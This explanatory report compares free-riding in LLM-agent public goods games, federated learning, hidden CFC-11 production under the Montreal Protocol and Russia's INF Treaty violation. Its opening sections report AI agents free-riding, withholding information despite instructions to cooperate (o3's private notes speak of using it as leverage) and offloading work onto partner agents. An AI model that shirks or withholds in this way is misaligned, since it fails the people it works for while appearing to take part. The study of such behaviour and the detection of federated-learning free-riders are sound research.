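| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
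| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The labels low, medium and high refer to how much reasoning o3-mini did before answering.

None of the conventional models free-rode, and each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Llama contributed as much as the people in the 2006 experiment, who gave 18.3 tokens on average. The agents also explained their decisions, and o1-mini's explanations were often frank. For example, one explanation was that contributing nothing in a group without sanctions would maximise its own payoff.

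All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so their lower cooperation may be due to how OpenAI trained them rather than to reasoning itself. When o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more on average, although it free-rode most often at its highest reasoning setting. The figures for that setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs.

Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Rewards only move tokens between members, but each token spent on a fine destroys four. At the highest reasoning setting, o3-mini's agents earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. With the same contributions and no fines, they would have earned about 47.5.

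GovSim, an earlier test built by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, had suggested that weaker models were the problem. Its agents draw on a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that smaller models kept depleting it despite good intentions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that prompts helped in GovSim, especially ones asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

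### How much depends on the prompt and the model

To check whether the wording mattered, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a story about a community project, with the same payoffs. Llama still never free-rode, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. They take this as a sign that the basic patterns hold, but a one-third drop is a large effect, if it is real. They ran each variation only once, and one gave a strange result. When the pool grew by 150% instead of 60%, which reduces what a player loses by contributing, o1-mini free-rode even more, 90% of the time.

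Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with 2026 models in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, but their game was considerably different. They asked three models to write complete strategies in advance and turn them into code. In each round, a strategy either contributes its whole token or keeps it, and the only information it receives is how many others contributed in the previous round. Half the time, the researchers prompted the models for strategies that served the group, and half the time for strategies that served the agent itself.

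| Model | Contributes, group-minded prompt | Contributes, selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The figures are averages over every possible history of a short four-player game. For Claude and GPT, the prompt made far more difference than the choice between the two models. Gemini's group-minded strategies were the least cooperative, mostly contributing only if all three other players had just done so. But groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, because the players kept contributing until late in the game. Groups of selfish GPT strategies did almost as badly as the game allows.

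Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and prompt earned more. When agents played in groups of four, 40% of users still had a group-minded agent at the end. In groups of 64, only 11% did, and total earnings were close to the minimum. One reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more and attract imitators. Another is that the pool doubles whatever the group size, so an agent that contributes a token loses half a token in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

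Other experiments suggest that newer models are conditional cooperators. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a repeated game. The models cooperated about five times as much with generous counterparts as with extortionate ones, and about one and a half times as much with counterparts who had a good reputation as with those who had a bad one.

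Punishment may work less well on AI agents than it did on Fehr and Gächter's students. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a punishment stage did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested, even though the 32-billion-parameter model aimed its fines at low contributors.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated more when their internal representations of information were more similar. It covers all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in four games, one of them a public goods game. Experiments that use copies of a single model, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* did, may therefore overestimate how well a mixed group would cooperate.

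### Leaving the work to teammates

In a public goods game, an agent keeps the tokens it doesn't contribute. Yadav and colleagues removed this motive for holding back. Ten agents running the same model each held some of 100 pieces of information and worked on tasks that required four pieces each. Agents could send each other pieces at no cost and keep their own copies. The instructions told them to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

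A simple program that requests what it needs, sends what others request and submits finished work completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although the game did not involve trading.

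The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The constant automatic requests may have changed its behavior. If so, the automated test overstates how much o3-mini withholds when requests aren't automated.

A small bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks. Spelling out the best procedure raised o3's output by 83%. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily.

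Training can also teach an agent to leave work to its partner. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system that trains two agents together, one to plan and the other to carry out the reasoning. After training, the second agent often left its steps blank, which pushed the work onto the planner and led to wrong answers. Training also caused it to influence the rest of the reasoning much less than the planner did. Instructions against trivial answers helped only a little.

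Social loafing is psychologists' term for people's tendency to make less effort as their team grows. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether language models also make less effort merely because they expect others to be working.

### How federated learning works

Several hospitals might want to train a model to read scans without pooling their patients' records. With federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes. A server sends everyone the current model. Each party trains it on its own data and returns an update, a long list of numbers saying how each part of the model should change. The server averages the updates, sends out the new model, and starts the next round. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, give the averaging step as

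new model = old model − η × (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n,

where G₁ to Gₙ are the updates from the n parties and η sets how far the model moves in each round. If ten parties would each send the same update but one sends only zeros, the model moves nine tenths as far. The idle party still receives the improved model.

A party to federated learning may free-ride because it has no suitable data, worries about revealing the data it has, or wants to save computing power. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) considers organisations that train a model together over a long period and are sometimes business competitors. One of them may train honestly at first and stop later because its budget or priorities change. A contract can require it to train, but doesn't show whether it did.

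The server receives only the participants' model updates. An update of all zeros would be obvious, so a free-rider has to send something that looks like the result of training. It can make up numbers or build an update from the shared models it received earlier. An update built this way is harder to detect because it comes from the honest participants' work.

### How the server can tell

A server with its own test data could check whether each update makes the model more accurate. According to Lin and colleagues, this catches a party that trains on unsuitable data, but an update that resembles everyone's average lowers accuracy too little to be detected. They therefore looked at the updates themselves.

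One clue that an update is invented is the standard deviation of its numbers, which may be too low or too high. Another is its direction, since honest parties with similar data will send updates that move the model in roughly the same direction. Neither clue is reliable alone. After about ten rounds, well-chosen random numbers had the same standard deviation as honest updates, while updates derived from earlier models had much the same direction as honest ones.

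Anomaly detection looks for more complicated differences. Lin and colleagues first trained a small network to compress and reconstruct each update, expecting it to reconstruct unusual updates poorly. In one test with 100 parties, the network reconstructed the free-rider's update better than any other, probably because the numbers in that update varied so little that they were easy to memorise. A more elaborate version used the size and direction of the reconstruction error, and the final version added the spread of the update's numbers.

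The final version of the detector picked out a single free-rider among 100 parties in every test Lin and colleagues describe. With 20 free-riders, no threshold caught them all without accusing honest parties, and detection worsened as their share grew. Lin and colleagues used a simple network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, and they assumed that free-riders never train.

A party that trains at first and then stops is harder to catch. Nakamura examined an existing method in which each party also reports how often different parts of the model changed during its training. The server adds up the reports over all rounds and looks for outliers. When some parties stopped training after two honest rounds, their early reports hid what they did later. On handwritten digits, the method's F1 score, which combines missed free-riders with false alarms, averaged between 0.17 and 0.41, depending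 on the type of fake and how the data were distributed. A perfect detector scores 1.

Nakamura's own method judges each round separately. The server works out what a fake report derived from its earlier models would look like, then flags as suspect any party whose report resembles that fake or differs sharply from the other parties' reports. In the main tests, one of ten parties stopped training after the second round. The method's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and type of fake report.

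Detection methods with the same F1 score can make different errors. With one free-rider and nine honest parties, a method with an F1 of 0.90 could catch the free-rider in 82% of rounds and never accuse an honest party. It could also catch the free-rider every time but falsely accuse each honest party in about 2.5% of rounds. If those false accusations are independent, it would accuse at least one honest party in about a fifth of rounds.

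The lowest average was 0.861, for data distributed unevenly among the parties. Four of the five repetitions went well, but in the fifth, an honest party's report happened to resemble a fake. If the other four scored about the same as each other, the average and standard deviation imply that the fifth scored about 0.39. Real organisations have only one distribution of data, and if it is an unlucky one, the same honest party may repeatedly come under suspicion.

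Another approach is to look for direct evidence that a party trained. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) does this with privacy attacks, which are techniques for inferring what data went into a model. These attacks also give the server a way to learn about the parties' private data, which federated learning is meant to protect.

Stronger privacy can make free-riders harder to find. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server, which Lin and colleagues expect to make detection difficult. It would also prevent the server from attributing a bad result to any one party. But another privacy measure helped detection in their tests. When parties took part in only some rounds, free-riders had to work from older models, and all 20 stood out.

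### Measuring contributions with the Shapley value

The server can try to measure how much each party improves the model, rather than look for signs of cheating. A common measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the amount a party adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model together. Training with A alone makes the model 24 percentage points more accurate than an untrained one, and training with B alone makes it 18 points more accurate. Training with both A and B adds 30 points rather than the sum of 42, because their patients overlap. C hasn't done any training, so it adds nothing to any combination.

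| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **18** | **12** | **0** |

The three values add up to the full 30 points. A simpler method is to remove each hospital in turn and measure how much accuracy falls, but this credits A with only 12 points and B with 6. The other 12 points come from what the model can learn from either hospital, so removing only one of them doesn't lose those points.

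The calculation needs a result for every combination of parties. Three hospitals have seven combinations, ten have 1,023, and a hundred have about 10^30. The server can't train that many models, so with larger groups it has to estimate the values. It also needs test data of its own, which it may not have.

Some newer methods score contributions without test data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests one on groups of five parties, where the free-rider copies a very small amount of data until it appears to have as much as the others. The method flags parties whose scores are far from the rest. It detected free-riders less well early in training, when it also sometimes flagged honest parties.

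### Honest parties with unusual data

Now suppose that C is an honest hospital that treats only patients with a rare disease, who make up 3% of the server's test cases. If C's records let the model diagnose all of these patients but have no other effect, C's Shapley value is 3, compared with 18 for A and 12 for B. In a test set of 200 patients, C's score would depend on just six people. If half the test cases had the disease, C's value would be 50, while A's and B's would fall to about 9 and 6. C can therefore look like the most valuable party or almost like a free-rider, depending on which test cases are chosen.

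Comparing updates raises the same problem, because a hospital with unusual patients will change the model in unusual ways. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) calls such parties Mavericks and includes them in a test alongside free-riders. Its method separated the parties that added information from those that didn't. This test is more useful than one that only checks whether a method can find outliers.

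A free-rider can stand out even when many honest parties have unusual data. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, most parties had examples of only one digit, so honest updates differed widely. A free-rider that sent something close to the average stood out because its numbers varied less than the others'. Honest parties are most at risk of being mistaken for free-riders when only one or two of them have unusual data.

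Wrongful penalties also do more harm in that case. Students who were wrongly punished gave less afterwards, and a hospital that the server wrongly excludes may leave altogether. If it was the only one treating a rare disease, the other hospitals cannot replace its records.

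## Hidden CFC-11 production under the Montreal Protocol

In federated learning, the server can at least examine what each party sends. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relied on states to report their own production of banned chemicals. When somebody secretly kept making one of them, CFC-11, scientists detected this by measuring the air.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. In the stratosphere, the gas releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. CFC-11 still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere.

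### What states owed and what they reported

Under the Protocol, each state contributed by restricting its CFC production. Developed countries stopped first, and the rest had until 2010 to end all production for uses that release CFCs into the air. States also had to report any CFCs they still made, including accidental by-products, to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

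The table compares these reports with emissions estimates, based on air measurements, from *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The figures are in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Reported production | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 72.6 | 92.0 |
| 2000 | 44.1 | 67.3 |
| 2005 | 13.9 | 54.4 |
| 2010 | 0.4 | 51.1 |
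| 2012 | 0.3 | 50.9 |
| 2014 | 0.1 | 68.9 |
| 2016 | – | 68.0 |

CFC-11 emissions can continue for decades after production stops, because old foam and refrigeration equipment leak. The gas still held in these products, known as the bank, amounted to about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. CFC-11 that leaks legally from an old building is the same as CFC-11 from an illegal factory, so the emissions in 2010 were not a sign of a breach. The rise in emissions after 2012 was suspicious because a bank that nobody refills should release less each year.

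### Inferring emissions from the air

Nobody measures global emissions directly. Scientists infer them from the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, M, which changes each year by emissions, E, minus natural loss. The loss is M divided by the gas's average lifetime, τ:

change in M = E − M/τ.

If M falls by a fraction r in a year, the change is −rM, and so

E = M × (1/τ − r).

Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, which means that natural processes remove 1/57.5 of the gas, or 1.74%, each year. If all emissions stopped, the total would fall at that rate. The more slowly it falls, the higher emissions must be.

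From 2002 to 2012, it fell by 0.8% a year, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, which the Protocol's own scientific panel produced. Emissions were therefore replacing about 0.94% of the total each year. Montzka and colleagues put them at 54,000 tonnes, which implies that the atmosphere held about 5.75 million tonnes. From 2014 to 2018, the decline slowed to 0.5% a year. The total had by then shrunk to about 5.4 million tonnes, so

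E = 5,400,000 × (0.0174 − 0.005) ≈ 67,000 tonnes a year.

The researchers' own calculation, which treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, also gives 67,000 tonnes for 2014–2016. That is 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than in 2002–2012. (The ± figures here are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within the range.)

The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell throughout this period. To notice the breach, scientists had to know how fast it should have been falling, because anyone who checked only that it was falling would have concluded that the treaty was working.

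The lifetime is uncertain and could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years, but a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction. With a lifetime of 52 years, the formula gives about 65,000 tonnes for the first period and 77,000 for the second, so the rise is still about 12,000 tonnes. Scientists can therefore be more confident that emissions rose than about their level in any one year.

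### Ruling out innocent explanations

The decline in CFC-11 could also slow even if emissions stayed the same. Natural processes destroy CFC-11 only in the stratosphere, so changes in how air circulates between the stratosphere and the ground can alter measurements at the surface.

Forecasters expected the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 to speed up after 2002 as the bank of CFC-11 in existing products emptied, but it stayed steady for ten years. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, later corrected for air circulation and found that emissions had been falling by about 2% a year over that decade. If scientists had announced secret production in 2010 because the decline was too slow, they would have blamed factories for a discrepancy partly caused by air circulation.

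Montzka and colleagues ran detailed atmospheric models with real weather data for the years after 2012. They estimated in 2018 that atmospheric circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions. When they held emissions constant, the simulated CFC-11 declined faster than the real gas did. After a smaller correction for circulation in their 2021 paper, estimated emissions were still about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2018 than in 2008–2012.

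The bank was another possible source, since demolishing old buildings releases gas from their foam. If the production reports were accurate, the share of the bank escaping each year must have doubled in about 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues thought improbable. Emissions from demolition should also have appeared first in developed countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet emissions in the United States fell between 2008 and 2014. Chemical plants can make some CFC-11 by accident, but probably little, and they would normally capture most of it, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

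### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The air measurements also gave clues about who was responsible. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a gas released in the north is more concentrated there. After 2012, the difference in CFC-11 between north and south grew by 50%. Slower mixing could have caused this only if the mixing time had risen from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of other gases showed that it had changed by less than 10%.

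Another clue came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. Every autumn since 2009, the levels of two other industrial chemicals emitted by factories in eastern Asia had risen and fallen together at the observatory. CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. But Hawaii is too far from Asia to map the sources from there, and Montzka and colleagues said in 2018 that they could not firmly identify the origin.

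*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 concentrations there jump when the wind brings polluted air and drop back when the wind changes. The researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution travels and worked out which emissions would produce the measured peaks. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

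Chipperfield and colleagues put the increase in emissions from eastern China at 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or 60 ± 40% of the global increase, which could mean anywhere from a fifth of it to all of it. The station data are therefore strong evidence that emissions from eastern China rose, but much weaker evidence of the region's share of the global increase. In 2021, scientists had still not located the rest. Few parts of the world have stations close enough to measure regional emissions in this way, so a factory elsewhere would have added to the global total without anyone being able to locate it.

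Carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, helps to show that somebody was producing new CFC-11 and not just releasing old stocks. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to about 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back, a pattern that leaks from old foam would not explain.

### What the factories said

In July 2018, two months after the discovery, a campaign group called the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) published *Blowing It*, for which its investigators posed as buyers and questioned companies that make foam. EIA told a meeting of the treaty's parties that week that 18 of the 21 companies surveyed, in ten Chinese provinces, had confirmed using CFC-11. Producers and traders told the investigators that most Chinese foam makers still used the gas because it was cheaper and worked better.

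These conversations are weak evidence about the whole industry, because a trader has some reason to tell a customer that everyone breaks the rule. They are better evidence about the companies themselves, and laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies supplied. EIA calculated that foam making on the scale the companies described could explain most of the extra emissions.

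The interviews and the air measurements are also unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. An error in the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 could skew the emissions estimated from air measurements, but it would not affect whether factory managers admitted using the chemical.

### Inspections and the fall in emissions

China told the other parties in 2018 and 2019 that its inspectors had found banned substances in factories, but in far smaller amounts than the air measurements implied. According to a press release on the science news service idw, China also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. The trade publication HVAC&R News reported in *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* that the environment ministry disputed the findings from the Korean and Japanese stations but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. An association of Chinese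 plastics companies called on its members to boycott illegal foam-blowing agents, and EIA welcomed the call.

Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the same as before the breach. By early 2020, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining at 1.0% a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The pandemic can't have caused the fall in emissions, because they had returned to their earlier level before it began. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, so emissions probably dropped elsewhere too.

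Montzka and colleagues credit stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere for the fall in CFC-11 emissions. This is likely, but some producers may have cut back before anyone had published evidence of the breach, in which case exposure ended a breach that was already shrinking. Factories usually make CFC-12 alongside CFC-11, and CFC-12 emissions from eastern China dropped suddenly in about 2016. Emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, another chemical associated with CFC-11 production, dropped in about 2017.

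Inspectors found far less CFC-11 production than atmospheric measurements implied. Only part of the CFC-11 used to make foam escapes during manufacture, and the rest stays in the foam. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10% escapes while factories make the gas and another 17 to 50% while they blow the foam, for a total of between a fifth and a little over half. Montzka and colleagues concluded that secret production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. By comparison, the legal output of all developing countries combined peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s. Production on that scale is hard to hide in a few small workshops, so inspectors either missed most of it or arrived after it had stopped.

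Measuring an outcome is therefore an imperfect way to check a promise about something else. States had promised not to make CFC-11, but scientists could measure only the gas that escaped. The foam made in those years still holds between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out for decades even if nobody makes more.

### Five years to detection

Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public first heard of it in May 2018, a detection lag of about five years. It took another year to trace a large part of the rise to eastern China. The lag may have been longer if measured from the first illegal production, because much of the gas stays in the foam at first.

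Part of the delay was ordinary scientific procedure, as the journal received the 2018 paper in November 2017 and published it six months later. Much of the rest was probably unavoidable with this method, because variations in air circulation can distort emission estimates over periods of up to three to five years. Scientists therefore need several years of data to tell a breach from a change in air circulation. In the public goods game, a lag of five yearly rounds deters only players whose weight on the next year, δ, is at least 0.87, and a factory owner who expects to be in business for only a few years would give it less weight.

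Stations near likely sources could shorten the lag, because nearby pollution stands out more clearly than a small change in the global average. Delegates from nearly 150 parties met in Quito in November 2018 and unanimously ordered investigations by two of the Protocol's expert panels (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2018). A 2019 decision dealt with strengthening enforcement. By 2021, the parties were also taking steps to extend atmospheric measurements in key regions, according to Ray Weiss, one of the scientists who run the global network (University of Bristol, 2021). EIA (2021) objected that nobody yet knew the exact scale of the emissions or how much gas remained in the bank.

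### Why the treaty held

The Protocol binds states, so the foam makers in Shandong and Hebei had made no commitment to other countries. They broke Chinese law to save money, and the damage to the ozone layer harmed everyone. China, however, had committed to ending production on its territory and reporting any that remained. If factories there were making thousands of tonnes a year, China was not meeting that commitment, whether or not the government knew. Air measurements can't show whether the government tolerated the illegal production or failed to notice it, and the interviews were about companies.

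This uncertainty may have made the dispute easier to settle. The other parties could ask China to enforce its own law, and China could close factories without admitting that it had deceived anyone. A state that secretly builds a banned weapon, as the United States accused Russia of doing under the INF Treaty, cannot blame private firms.

The other parties also had little reason to retaliate. If they had resumed making CFC-11, they would have damaged the ozone layer that protected them too, and foam makers had other blowing agents. Like the three remaining contributors in the public goods game, they were better off continuing to comply. The breach was also small compared with what the treaty had achieved. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 4% of peak global emissions, which were about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

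Because emissions fell in time, Chipperfield and colleagues expect the breach to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Their forecast assumes states comply from now on. If production had continued at the same rate for decades, the delay would have been much longer, and the other parties would have had less reason to be patient.

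## Russia's missile violation and the end of the INF Treaty

CFC-11 emissions fell soon after scientists exposed the secret production. By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, ended in August 2019 after the United States accused Russia of secretly building a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation for years while deploying the missile.

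### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which follow an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, but not missiles launched from ships or planes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a report for US lawmakers, describes how the two sides checked on each other. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited listed bases, storage depots and repair sites at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile assembly plant in each country, but they had no right to go anywhere else. The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in May 2001,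 and each side then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

A party could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, recalls in his memoir that Sergei Ivanov, a former Russian defence minister, told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to withdraw to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed opening the treaty to every country that had the missiles it banned. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined.

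Russia stayed in the treaty while secretly violating it, which kept the United States bound by its limits. If Russia had given notice of withdrawal, the United States could have built the same missiles six months later.

### How two kinds of test hid one missile

The treaty contained an exception that made a breach easier to hide. A country could test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing.

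*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, explains how Russia used this exception. According to Coats, Russia began developing the missile, which it calls the 9M729 and the United States calls the SSC-8, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one.

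Neither flight looks like a breach by itself. A missile that flies 1,000 km from a fixed stand may be meant for a ship, and one that flies 400 km from a truck may be unable to go farther. Only an observer who knows that both flights used the same type of missile can tell that Russia has a banned weapon. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it can cover before its fuel runs out, so flying it a shorter distance did not make it legal.

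The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this pattern partly explains why the Obama administration had not published "smoking gun" evidence. The pattern also explains some of the delay in reaching a finding. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. The missile could have been a legal one for ships or aircraft, and the United States learned only later in the testing that it was ground-launched.

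Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, because inspectors could visit only the listed sites, but they would have made it riskier for Russia to keep the missile there.

### Eleven years from test to withdrawal

The main dates, from the Congressional Research Service and Coats, are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins the tests |
| Late 2011 | The US administration tells Congress of its concerns |
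| May 2013 | US officials first raise them with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| By 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| November 2016 | The treaty's compliance commission meets for the first time since 2000 |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States publishes the name 9M729 |
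| December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the US finding |
| February 2019 | Both sides suspend the treaty, and the United States gives notice |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Two US senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet about the tests to avoid endangering New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate was debating at the time. The difficulty of identifying the missile is a reasonable explanation for the first few years of silence. Neither that difficulty nor New START, which had already come into force in February 2011, explains why the United States waited some 18 months after telling Congress before raising the matter with Russia.

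In the public goods game, the other players stop contributing as soon as they detect a breach. The United States seriously suspected a Russian breach by late 2011 but kept complying with the treaty until 2019. If each year counts as a round, a response after three rounds deters players who give the next round a weight, δ, of at least 0.79, while a response after eleven rounds deters only those with a δ of at least 0.94. A missile programme has different payoffs from the game, but the comparison shows that detecting a breach early does little to deter it if the response takes another eight years.

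Exposure may have delayed Russia's deployment of the missile. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that Russia had not deployed it because doing so would confirm the violation to the world. Russia deployed the missile a year later.

### Russia's denial

At first, Russia said it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. It also complained that the United States gave no details. The State Department replied that it had given Russia the name of the mobile launcher's chassis, the companies that built the missile and the coordinates of the tests. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until the United States published the missile's name.

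Russia then said the missile was an upgraded version of a missile for its short-range Iskander system and could not reach 500 km. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 km. In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister and said the missile was longer than an older model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

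This was poor evidence, because a 480-km flight shows only that a missile can fly at least that far, and nobody can measure range by looking at a canister. The main issue was the flights from the fixed launcher, and Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about them. But he was speaking for the accuser, and his statement included no data that an outsider could check.

Better evidence appeared six years after the treaty ended. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. Reuters reviewed pictures of debris marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, found the parts consistent with what he expected of the missile. A military source said that one 9M729 had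 flown more than 1,200 km.

If Russia fired the missile from its own territory, the markings and the location are strong evidence that the missile can now fly well beyond 500 km. Ukraine was asking for US long-range missiles at the time, so it had a reason to publicise the attacks. The simpler explanation for the range is that the United States was right about it all along, although Russia could have extended it after 2019.

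### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2017) declared that the United States was complying with the treaty, but NATO was not a neutral judge, because the United States is a member.

Russia's weakest charge against the United States concerned target missiles. The United States tests its missile defences by shooting at rockets, some of which use engines from retired long-range missiles. One such target, the Hera, flew about 1,000 km. But the treaty banned missiles that a country had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and these targets carried no warheads. The treaty also explicitly allowed the use of old rocket stages in research.

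Russia had a better textual case on armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that description. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because someone pilots it from the ground, but that reading seems strained. US officials argued more convincingly that a drone releases its weapon and flies home, whereas a missile destroys itself. The treaty's drafters were evidently thinking of missiles, and the United States never hid its drones.

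Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a launcher on US warships that can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. In 2016, a missile defence site in Romania began operating with a land-based version. A Tomahawk fired from there would have been a banned weapon. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the software and fire-control hardware for Tomahawks and had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

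No public evidence shows that the United States broke the treaty in Romania. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reproduces the treaty's text, which defines a launcher by the kind of missile it is for, and no one had fired a banned missile from the site. But Russia could not see what software the launchers contained. Some other arms control treaties require similar weapons with different purposes to look different, but the INF Treaty did not.

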